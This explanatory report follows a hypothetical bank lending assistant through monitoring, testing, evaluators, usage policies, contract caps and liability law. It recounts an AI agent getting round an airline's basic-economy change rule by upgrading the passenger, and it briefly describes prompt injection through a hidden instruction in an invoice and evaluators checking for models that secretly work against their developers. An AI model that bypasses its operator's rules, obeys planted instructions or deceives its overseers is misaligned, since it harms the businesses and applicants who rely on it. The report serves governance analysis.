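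If EFS alerts about misuse go to the integrator, the people who investigate may work alongside the person who caused the alert. Someone who steals an integrator's login could also reach several clients through it. It would be safer for the bank's own security team to receive a copy of every alert about the bank's system, and the bank can ask for this in the contract.

Anthropic's temporary ZDR covers customers' "own internal business applications", which may not include a service that an integrator runs for others. Some products built on Claude can extend ZDR to their own business customers on terms agreed with Anthropic, which is also working to support third-party products under EFS. Until it does, a bank that would qualify for the stronger privacy terms if it bought directly may not get them through its integrator.

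### Verified access for security work

Houze's example of suspicious behaviour also fits the ordinary work of a security consultant. An integrator that checks a bank's code for weaknesses will ask a model many questions that look like preparations for an attack. Developers therefore approve certain organisations to use models or settings that refuse less of this work.

Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells Fable to customers generally but limits Mythos to approved partners. DXC's Frontier Code Assurance uses Mythos, so a bank using that service can benefit from the restricted model without having access itself.

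Approval can bring more monitoring as well as more freedom. Google doesn't normally apply its Advanced AI logging to recent Opus and Sonnet models, but it does when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. This seems sensible, since the logs may be the only way to tell an approved consultant from somebody who has stolen the consultant's login. But the logs will also contain details of weaknesses in the bank's systems, possibly before anyone has fixed them.

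The bank also depends on an approval that it doesn't control. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company suspend a customer's access to such a programme or end the programme, with whatever notice the programme's own terms provide. If Anthropic removed an integrator from the programme, every client of that integrator's security service could lose the model at once, including those that had done nothing wrong.

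### What each company would miss

This monitoring would probably not catch the fault in the lending assistant. The classifiers detect signs of attacks, fraud and similar abuse, and a loan assistant that underestimates a photographer's income shows none of these signs. Her request comes from a legitimate bank, concerns an ordinary loan and produces a plausible answer. Anthropic could store it for 30 days or much longer without receiving an alert.

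If the integrator had put both her invoices and the estimate in the prompt, a person at the developer who read the request would see them and might notice that the sum was wrong. That person wouldn't see the rest of her loan file or know whether the loan officer had corrected the figure. The fictional bank has all of this information, and can compare the estimate with her later tax return if she provides one. But if the fault is in the developer's model, it may also affect other banks, whose loans this bank can't see.

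| Layer | What it sees | What it can stop | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts and outputs on some routes, alerts or nothing on others | Requests that its classifiers catch; a customer's access | What the loan officer decided, or whether the estimate was right |
| Cloud host | Account activity, plus stored traffic for some models | A model or an entire account | Whether an answer suits the bank's purpose |
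| Integrator | Prompts, tool calls and drafts, if it logs them | A tool call, a draft or the whole assistant | How loans turn out, unless the bank shares this |
| Client | The loan file, the decision and later repayments | Any decision; its own use of the assistant | Whether other banks have the same fault |
| Applicant | Her own documents and the refusal | Nothing directly, though she can complain | How the assistant treated other applicants |

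The integrator is probably in the best position to notice a fault that several banks share, because it may run much the same assistant for all of them. If loan officers at three banks keep raising the assistant's income estimates for self-employed applicants, the integrator could see the pattern, provided it logs the corrections and has permission to compare them across clients. A bank's confidentiality terms may well forbid that comparison. Banks could allow the integrator to share counts of corrections by type of applicant among them, which would reveal no customer's name and pose little risk to anyone's privacy.

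## Who tests the system before and after it goes live

Routine monitoring would probably miss the fault in the lending assistant, so somebody would have to find it by testing. The developer, the integrator and the bank can each run tests, but they test different things.

### The model, the application and the use

The developer tests the model before release to learn what it can do, what it refuses and how it behaves under attack. The developer has to use general tasks because it doesn't know what most customers will build.

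The integrator tests the application it has built around the model. It might run several hundred old loan files through the assistant to see whether the assistant opens the right accounts, reads payslips correctly and stays within its limits.

The client bank then validates the system for its own use, as model-risk rules generally call for. It needs to know whether the recommendations are good enough for its applicants, under its lending rules, when its loan officers read them.

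Suppose the integrator has instructed the assistant to estimate income from the last three months of deposits. This works for people with a salary, but a photographer who earns most of her money at summer weddings and applies in February will get an estimate that is far too low. The developer couldn't have caught this, because it tested the model before the instruction existed. The integrator's tests may not catch it either, since the assistant is following the instruction correctly. The mistake only shows up when somebody compares the estimates with what self-employed applicants earn.

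Even the bank can miss an error that mostly affects one group of applicants. Suppose a tenth of applicants are self-employed, and the assistant gets a tenth of their estimates badly wrong but everyone else's right. A random sample of 200 files would contain about 20 self-employed applicants and two bad estimates, so the assistant would score 99 percent. A sample with 20 self-employed applicants also has a 12 percent chance of containing no bad estimates. If the bank tested 200 self-employed applicants separately, it would expect about 20 bad estimates and could hardly miss them.

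| What is tested | Who usually tests it | What a good result shows | What remains unknown about the lending assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The model reads and calculates well in general | Whether the integrator's instructions produce the right income |
| The application | Integrator | The assistant uses the right records and respects its limits | Whether its estimates suit this bank's applicants |
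| The use | Client | Recommendations are good enough for this bank | Whether they stay good after something changes |

Testing also has to continue after launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company first tried out internally. Employees saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to write new tests. A bank knows less about the model it deploys than OpenAI knew about its own, so it should also expect some failures that its tests missed.

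### What a system card covers

Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, covers coding, computer use and customer service, as well as refusals, social bias, signs of deception and the potential to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also covers prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model will read. These results are useful to a bank, because a loan applicant could submit an invoice containing a hidden instruction to approve the loan.

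The card can't show whether the bank's assistant treats self-employed applicants fairly, because that depends on software and records Anthropic has never seen. One customer-service result shows how a developer's view of good behaviour can differ from a client's. Claude played an agent for an airline that didn't allow changes to basic economy tickets. It found that it could upgrade the passenger to a better cabin and then change the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure, while Anthropic presented it as insightful problem-solving. Only a real airline could decide whether to welcome this workaround or treat it as a loophole in its fare rules.

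Other safety documents are even less relevant to a client's concerns. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report goes through possible threats one by one and covers events only up to July 15, according to the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Outside tests before a release can be narrow too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about the test.

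### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, both developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they can see much more than a finished model. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given the METR team equipment, workspace and access to its tools. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can, however, require METR to remove some confidential information.

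METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions. In a companion review, it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

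OpenAI signed up four assessors in November:

| Assessor | Arrangement | What it will examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and the monitoring of its models |
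| Transluce | Six weeks on site | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | Researchers placed with OpenAI | The model's internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve training |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the access fell short of the promise. For instance, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

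None of this work extends to client deployments. OpenAI said the first assessments would focus on models "during training and internal use", and METR's list of publications, which goes back to 2023, has no title about a live system at a bank, insurer or airline. Clients do benefit indirectly, because a model that deceives its developer could also deceive a bank, and the bank has almost no chance of detecting this by itself.

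Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. The paper is about AI companies, but its argument applies at least as well to an integrator that runs the same agents for dozens of clients. An evaluator who spent six weeks inside DXC could compare how different clients use OASIS, how often their staff reject its proposals and what happens afterwards. A bank would probably learn more about its own risks from this comparison than from another test of the model.

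Accenture, which Anthropic has also hired as an evaluator, comes closest to filling this gap because it builds AI systems for clients. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names this experience as an advantage. But the work it describes focuses on the model and consists of trying to provoke bad behaviour, assessing alignment and testing safeguards.

Accenture's independence is also harder to defend than METR's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the principle that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for the evaluation, though Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. METR runs on donations, though it accepts model access and free usage from AI companies.

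### What integrators publish about their own controls

Integrators publish more about how they divide work between agents and people than about how often the results are wrong. DXC describes OASIS as a system in which agents handle high-volume and routine work while experts apply judgment. DXC has also added its own training for engineers who will work in regulated settings, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

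According to a case study by Anthropic, insurers that process claims on DXC's platforms used to have intake backlogs of several days, which now last minutes or less. Claims adjusters can focus their judgment "where it matters rather than across everything". Bill Pieroni of DXC praised Claude for flagging uncertainty and asking questions instead of guessing.

This is a sensible use of adjusters' time if the system can identify which claims need it. The difficult cases are those where the model is wrong but shows no uncertainty, like the lending assistant's confident estimate of the photographer's income. An insurer can measure how common these are by having adjusters fully review a random sample of claims the system treated as routine. It should ask its integrator for that error rate before asking about speed.

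Some companies also point to certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and integrators including Cognizant also hold one. The standard covers an organisation's "AI management system", meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, monitoring and procedures for correcting problems. An auditor from a certification body examines documents, interviews staff and checks whether the organisation follows its own procedures.

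The auditor doesn't measure whether a particular assistant estimates income correctly, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy. An integrator with a process for finding and fixing errors could therefore hold a valid certificate while the lending assistant rejects people it shouldn't. A certificate can also cover only part of a company, so a bank should check that it covers the team running the bank's system, and then ask for the assistant's own test results.

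### DXC's code and the arithmetic of review

DXC's main evidence that it can use Claude safely is the OASIS platform. According to Anthropic, Claude generated more than 95 percent of the platform's code, which software engineers then reviewed, and DXC estimates that this made development ten times faster. The announcement doesn't include the number of reviewers, the time they spent or the faults they found.

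The speed-up is an estimate by a company that benefits from a large number, and even programmers with no such interest can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how much Claude helped DXC, but it is a good reason to want measured times instead of recollections.

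If the estimate is right, review becomes the bottleneck. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a team makes 50 changes to its software each week and spends 100 hours reviewing them:

- Before the speed-up, each change gets 100 ÷ 50 = 2 hours of review.
- After a tenfold speed-up, the team makes 500 changes, and each gets 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes.
- To keep two hours per change, the team would need 1,000 hours a week, which is the full working time of 25 people instead of two and a half.

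The result is the same if the team uses its speed to finish one product in a tenth of the time, because reviewers then have a tenth as many weeks to look at the same number of changes.

DXC may have avoided this by moving programmers from writing code to reviewing it, which seems natural when Claude writes most of it. Automated tests can catch many faults, and another model can check the code before the engineers do. Twelve minutes may also be plenty for a one-line change. But the calculation shows why a client whose payments depend on the code needs to know more than that it was "reviewed by engineers". The client could ask how many lines each reviewer approves in a day, and how many faults the reviewers missed.

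### How well people catch AI errors

Recent experiments suggest that AI assistance can change what human reviewers look for. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Tufano and colleagues had 29 programming experts review software, some starting from a review written by a language model. Those who started from the model's review concentrated on the places it flagged. They found more minor problems but no more serious ones than those who worked without it, and they saved no time.

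In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, then quizzed them on their understanding of the code. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent, against 67 percent for those without one, and the gap was largest on questions about finding faults. This matters for integrators that hope to train their next generation of reviewers on the job with AI assistants.

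*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is especially close to the lending example. In its experiment, about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy made lending or hiring decisions with advice from either an AI system that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either. Their oversight therefore didn't prevent discrimination, even though they were the kinds of professionals a bank would ask to provide it.

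Training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received advice with errors planted in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic scores averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for doctors who received correct advice. The comparison shows that many doctors failed to correct the planted errors, but not how they would have scored without advice.

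These experiments are small or artificial. A loan officer with years of experience, a full file and a stake in the outcome might do better, or she might do worse because she reads hundreds of drafts and most of them are fine. If one draft in 50 contains a serious mistake, 49 of every 50 checks will find nothing serious, which makes it hard to keep checking carefully.

A bank can test its own review by putting drafts with known errors into the loan officers' queue, counting how many the officers catch, and stopping those drafts before they affect a customer. It can also have officers estimate the income in some cases before they see the assistant's figure. A log showing that officers reject two percent of drafts is much weaker evidence, because the assistant might be wrong two percent of the time or ten. Developers' usage policies may require human review, but this achieves little if the reviewer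 approves nearly everything.

### Agents on banking and IT tasks

Tests of whole agents come closer to a client's work than tests of a model's general knowledge, though they still use invented organisations. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi et al., 2026) simulated a bank with about 700 internal documents. Agents had to find the rules that applied to a customer's request and change the customer's account correctly. The best models at the time completed only about a quarter of the tasks on a first attempt, and did worse when they had to succeed repeatedly.

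A bank needs an agent that succeeds repeatedly, but a client demonstration usually shows only one attempt. An agent that completes a task 90 percent of the time, with independent failures, will complete it four times in a row only 66 percent of the time.

IBM's *ITBench* (2025) applied a similar approach to the work that platforms like OASIS do. It gave agents realistic problems in running computer systems, such as finding the cause of an outage. The models of early 2025 solved roughly an eighth of the outage problems and a quarter of the security compliance problems. Current models would certainly do much better, so these scores are a poor guide to what OASIS can do today. The method is still useful, because an integrator can recreate past outages in a copy of a client's system and see whether the agent fixes them without breaking something else.

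The published evidence on DXC's insurance work is mostly about speed, as with the intake backlogs. Faster settlement is good for people with valid claims, but the evidence would be more convincing with a comparison of the AI agents' and experienced adjusters' decisions on the same claims, including how often each was wrong.

### When the model changes

A system's validation doesn't last, because developers keep replacing their models. Customers can usually keep requesting a particular version for a while, so a new release doesn't have to change the lending assistant immediately. Eventually the developer retires the old version, and requests for it fail.

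Anthropic's policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. A cloud host can set its own dates, and AWS has promised at least six months' notice for models on Bedrock. In the lending example, the notice goes to the integrator because it holds the account. If the integrator takes three weeks to pass on a 60-day notice, the bank has less than six weeks to test a replacement, approve it and train its loan officers. A bank whose validation normally takes three months would not finish before the old model is retired.

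The developer decides when to retire a version of the model, and the integrator often chooses the replacement. On a shared platform, the integrator may prefer to move every client at once, because supporting several versions costs more. The bank has the most to lose from a bad change but may be the last to hear about it, so it would be wise to negotiate a contractual right to refuse or delay changes.

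A newer model can be better overall but worse for a particular bank. For example, it might follow the instruction about three months of deposits more strictly than the old one, which sometimes used the invoices to correct the figure. The integrator should therefore rerun the application tests on every new version. The bank should also repeat its validation on a fixed set of old loan files, counting self-employed applicants separately. The two versions can then run side by side on new applications for a few weeks, with loan officers seeing only the old version's drafts.

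The same applies to smaller changes. An integrator can rewrite the standing instructions in an afternoon, and a developer can adjust the classifiers that block requests without changing the model's name. New instructions could have caused the photographer's problem just as easily as a new model, but the bank is less likely to hear about them. A sensible contract would require the integrator to record every such change and agree with the bank on which ones need a new test.

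Retiring a model also makes its past decisions harder to check. If the photographer complains after the developer has switched off the version that assessed her, the bank can't run her application through it again and would have only the records the integrator saved at the time of the assessment. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models, but this doesn't give customers continued access to them. Before agreeing to a retirement date, the bank could at least rerun a sample of its recent refusals on the old model.

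## What the contracts require and who pays for harm

When a fault gets past everyone's tests, the companies' contracts largely determine which of them bears the cost. The developers' standard terms are public and leave most of the risk with the integrator or the client. For the bank, the most important contract is the one with its integrator, which outsiders can rarely read.

### Which contracts exist, and which are public

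An integrator may have several contracts with the same developer. A partner agreement covers its membership of the partner programme, a customer agreement covers its use of the model, and a large alliance such as DXC's presumably has its own contract.

| Contract | What it covers | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and integrator: partner agreement | Membership of the programme | Anthropic's standard version, but not the Partner Program Guide that forms part of it |
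| Developer and integrator: alliance | Joint sales, training and products | Usually only the announcement |
| Developer and account holder | Use of the model | Standard terms, but not negotiated ones |
| Cloud host and account holder | Use of the host's platform | Standard terms, but not negotiated ones |
| Integrator and client | The finished system, its running and most liability | Rarely, except for some public bodies |

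The bank in the lending example has a contract only with the integrator, so any protection it wants has to come from the integrator's promises.

A client can also hire a developer such as OpenAI, which may then subcontract part of the work to a service company. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) lists the safeguards that such subcontractors must maintain, but they cover data security, not who pays for a bad loan decision.

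### What a partner owes Anthropic

Under Anthropic's standard partner agreement, the words "Anthropic Partner" on an integrator's website mean only that the integrator belongs to the partner programme, though a bank might take them to mean that Anthropic guarantees the integrator's work. The integrator isn't Anthropic's agent in the legal sense, so it has no authority to make promises that bind Anthropic. If its salesperson tells the bank that Claude never misreads a payslip, the bank will generally have to hold the integrator to that promise, not Anthropic.

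The agreement also contains an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from certain legal claims. If an outsider sues Anthropic over a project under the programme, the integrator has to defend Anthropic and pay any award. It doesn't have to pay to the extent that Anthropic's acts or omissions directly caused the claim, or that the allegation arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of the law or breach of the agreement. In return, Anthropic covers partners only against claims that their permitted use of its trademarks violates somebody else's rights.

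Much could depend on the word "directly". If Claude misread an invoice and the integrator's software passed on the wrong figure without checking it, Anthropic could argue that the missing check caused the refusal, and the integrator could argue that the misreading did. If they couldn't settle, an arbitrator would decide, and because arbitration is usually private, other partners might never learn of the decision.

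For most other disputes under the agreement, neither side owes the other more than $50,000 in total, and neither owes anything for lost profits. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, fraud, wilful misconduct or a partner's breach of confidentiality. An integrator could therefore owe Anthropic millions over one client's project, while Anthropic would probably owe the integrator at most $50,000 for wrongly expelling it from the programme.

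Anthropic can immediately expel a partner for a dangerous breach of the usage policy, but this ends only the partner's membership. The integrator's right to use Claude comes from its customer agreement, which Anthropic has to suspend or end separately. The lending assistant could therefore keep running after the integrator that built it loses its partner status.

These standard terms describe the position of a ten-person consultancy better than that of DXC or Accenture. A partner can negotiate its own agreement with Anthropic, which overrides the standard terms wherever they conflict, and the largest integrators have the bargaining power to ask for one. The standard agreement gives no rights to outsiders, so neither the bank nor a loan applicant could enforce it.

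### What the developers promise their customers

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for judging whether Claude's answers suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. Anthropic doesn't promise that the answers are accurate, but it does cover customers against intellectual property claims, for example if a publisher sues over a passage that Claude reproduced. This cover excludes claims that arise from combining Claude with other companies' technology, which is what integrators are paid to do.

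In return, the customer covers Anthropic against outsiders' claims that relate to the data the customer submits or to a breach of the usage policy. That data includes everything the lending assistant sends to Claude, such as the integrator's instructions and the photographer's invoices.

OpenAI's terms are similar but differ on some points that matter to an integrator. The table compares Anthropic's current terms with OpenAI's May 2025 terms.

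| | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | The service will match its documentation in all important respects, but may be inaccurate |
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Its data; breaches of the usage policy and some other terms | Its content; breaches of the agreement; any application it builds |
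| Cap on most other liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Outside the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and unpaid fees |

Under those OpenAI terms, an integrator has to cover claims about its application even if it followed every rule. OpenAI replaced the terms on January 1, 2026. According to *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, the new version still ties the cap to 12 months. An integrator that buys from OpenAI today should check whether the new version also keeps the clause about applications.

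OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make customers responsible for what its agent features do on their behalf and for supervising them in proportion to the possible consequences. They also describe the output of OpenAI's financial products as informational and leave customers responsible for their decisions. These clauses cover OpenAI's own products and may not apply to an assistant that an integrator builds through the programming interface, but they allocate risk in the same way.

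Customers have even less protection when they use beta services, for which Anthropic gives no indemnity and limits its liability to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower. These terms could apply to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the privacy system that entered public beta in November, unless Anthropic has agreed other terms with the customers using it. Buying Claude through a cloud host doesn't make up for the missing protection, because Anthropic accepts no responsibility for the host's platform.

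### The usage policy since November 2026

These contracts protect the people a system affects mainly by requiring the customer to follow the usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats 11 kinds of recommendation about individuals as high-risk, including those on credit, insurance, employment, healthcare access and public benefits.

The policy requires meaningful human review before anyone acts on such a recommendation. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The customer must clearly tell the affected person that AI was involved, but doesn't have to name Claude.

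The lending assistant falls under these rules because it recommends whether to grant a loan. It would be harder to classify if Claude only estimated the photographer's income and a fixed formula turned that estimate into a yes or no. The policy exempts internal analysis that isn't the final recommendation, and fixed formulas where the model exercises no judgement about the person. But it expressly covers creditworthiness assessments used for loan decisions, and estimating an irregular income takes judgement. A cautious integrator would have a loan officer review the estimate.

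Some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person don't need human review, where the law allows this:

- paying an insurance claim
- approving cover for care that a clinician has ordered
- granting eligibility for a healthcare service
- granting or continuing a public benefit

An insurer could therefore let Claude pay a claim in full, but an adjuster would have to review a refusal or a reduced payment. This seems sensible, because the insurer bears the cost of most overpayments and can decide how many checks are worth paying for. Credit isn't on the list, so a loan officer has to review approvals as well as refusals. Anthropic may have left credit out because a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it.

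The policy has separate rules for equipment that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt somebody. An airport baggage conveyor might be one example. A qualified person has to be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on speed or force have to come from the equipment or a separate controller, so that a wrong answer from the model can't override them. Most of the work the integrators have announced concerns software, but several of the deals include manufacturers.

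These rules have changed more than once. The 2024 version also had requirements for high-risk uses. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that those requirements applied to "consumer-facing" outputs and not to dealings between businesses. Under that version, an integrator could have argued that the lending assistant was exempt because its drafts went to the bank's own employees. The current version applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, whoever sees the output first.

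This change removes an argument that could have exempted much of what integrators build for banks and insurers. That makes it more than a clarification for them, although Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of its changes as clarifications.

The threshold for enforcement has changed too. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares the old and new wording and finds that Anthropic used to act if it learned of a breach, but can now act if it suspects one. Anthropic has also added warnings and limits on use to its possible responses, so it can respond without cutting off a bank's lending system.

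### Who checks that the bank follows the policy?

Anthropic can't see whether a bank does most of what the policy requires. Claude's part of the exchange looks the same whether the loan officer then spends ten minutes on the file or approves the draft unread.

Anthropic's commercial terms let it ask customers how they use Claude and require them to cooperate with reasonable requests. But in the lending example the customer is the integrator, which may not know how carefully the bank's loan officers read. Anthropic's right to inspect a partner's records doesn't extend to the bank.

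This leaves the bank to check itself. Its internal auditors can count how often loan officers catch planted errors, and they can read the files in which an officer overruled the assistant. The bank has a strong reason to do this, since it will usually be the first company a rejected applicant sues. But its auditors can check compliance with Anthropic's usage policy only if they know the policy applies. Anthropic addresses it to the end users of products built on Claude, yet the bank may never have agreed to it or even read it. The integrator should put the policy's requirements into its own contract with the bank, along with a duty to keep evidence of each review.

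The disclosure rule is much easier to check from outside than the human review requirement. An applicant can see whether the bank mentioned AI, and a consumer group could collect refusal letters from several banks and compare them, but nobody can tell from a letter whether the human review was meaningful.

### Following a €2 million claim

Suppose 400 self-employed applicants show that the bank wrongly refused them and that they lost an average of €5,000 each, mostly by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. Suppose also that a court orders the bank to pay the full €2 million. This assumes a lot in the applicants' favour. Banks are usually free to refuse a loan, so the applicants would need a legal ground such as discrimination or a breach of data protection law.

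The contract between the bank and the integrator is private, so its terms here are invented:

- The bank paid the integrator €600,000 for the assistant over the past year, and the contract caps the integrator's liability at one year's fees.
- The integrator is responsible to the bank for the whole assistant, including the model.
- The integrator paid €60,000 for Claude over the same year under Anthropic's standard terms.
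- Nobody committed fraud or broke the usage policy.

If the integrator's instruction to look at three months of deposits caused the bad estimates, the bank recovers €600,000 and bears the other €1.4 million. The integrator can't pass on its share, because the model followed that instruction.

If Claude misread the invoices, the integrator still owes the bank €600,000. It could try to recover some of this from Anthropic, but Anthropic's terms disclaim any promise of accuracy. Even if the claim succeeded, the cap would limit it to €60,000, leaving the integrator to bear €540,000. Anthropic would then have paid 3 percent of the total damage caused by its model's error.

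The applicants might sue Anthropic instead. If they won, Anthropic could demand that the integrator pay the award, arguing that the claim relates to the invoices and other data the integrator submitted. The indemnity in the partner agreement might also apply if the assistant counts as a project under the programme. Neither indemnity has a cap, so the integrator could owe the full €2 million. Anthropic would lose this protection to the extent that the claim arose from its own violation of the law, and a court that ordered it to pay may well have found such a violation.

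| What happens | Bank pays | Integrator pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants sue the bank; the integrator's instruction was wrong | €1.4 million | €600,000 | Nothing |
| Applicants sue the bank; the model was wrong and the integrator recovers the maximum | €1.4 million | €540,000 | €60,000 |
| Applicants sue the bank; the bank's own records were wrong | €2 million | Nothing | Nothing |
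| Applicants sue the developer; its indemnity applies in full | Nothing | €2 million | Nothing |

The bank can improve its position most by negotiating a higher cap on the integrator's liability. At three times the annual fee, the cap would be €1.8 million, and the bank would bear only €200,000 if the integrator's instruction was at fault. The integrator would probably charge more for this.

There is a good argument for a low cap on the developer's liability. Anthropic receives €60,000 in this example and has no control over which loans the bank refuses. If it had to insure every decision customers make with Claude, it would need to charge far more or refuse to serve banks. The bank chose to use the assistant and can check its results, so it makes sense for the bank to carry much of the risk.

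The argument is weaker when the same fault in a model affects many clients. If ten banks each lost €2 million this way through integrators on these terms, the damage would come to €20 million, but Anthropic would owe at most €600,000. Anthropic is the only company that could fix the model, yet it would have little to lose from the claims. Protecting its reputation and future sales may well matter more to it than €600,000, but the fault would threaten those only if somebody traced it to the model, which the contracts do little to encourage.

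### People who never signed a contract

None of these caps binds the photographer, who signed only her loan application. She can sue any company she has a legal claim against, and the companies can argue afterwards about who repays whom.

The client is the obvious party to sue when an AI system causes harm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after he travelled. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but few clients are likely to succeed with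 the same argument.

People who say software harmed them can also sue its supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success, and he alleged that it discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed his main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the work of rejecting candidates. In May 2025, the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The judge did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated.

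The judge's reasoning about agents matters to integrators because a court may look at who did the work, even if a contract states that no party is another's agent, as Anthropic's partner agreement does. An integrator whose assistant in effect rejects applicants could therefore face a similar claim. Mobley's case concerns American employment law, though, so a European borrower would have to rely on different rules.

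The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar conclusion in December 2023 about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. It held that SCHUFA itself was making an automated decision under data protection law if lenders relied heavily on its scores. If the bank's loan officers accept nearly every draft, applicants could make the same argument about whoever produces the income estimates. Careful human review would protect both the integrator and the photographer.

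### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud software, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

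The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. A developer could therefore have to compensate someone it has never dealt with, if its model counts as a component and made the integrator's product defective. Contracts can't limit this liability towards the injured person, so the €60,000 cap in the example would be no defence, though it could still affect how the companies split the compensation.

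The photographer would probably get nothing under this directive and would have to rely on other laws. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a more expensive loan, or discrimination by itself.

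The directive is more likely to matter for other systems that integrators run. If an agent installs a faulty update that erases customers' family photos from a telecoms company's storage service, those customers could have a claim. A photographer who lost wedding pictures she had taken for work couldn't claim for them under the directive. Factory workers could have a claim if a machine controlled by a model injured them.

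The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over other kinds of harm from AI, but announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw it. National law therefore still governs most claims like the photographer's, apart from those under EU rules on data protection and discrimination.

### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI, so a bank or an integrator may not be able to rely on its insurer to pay these claims. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

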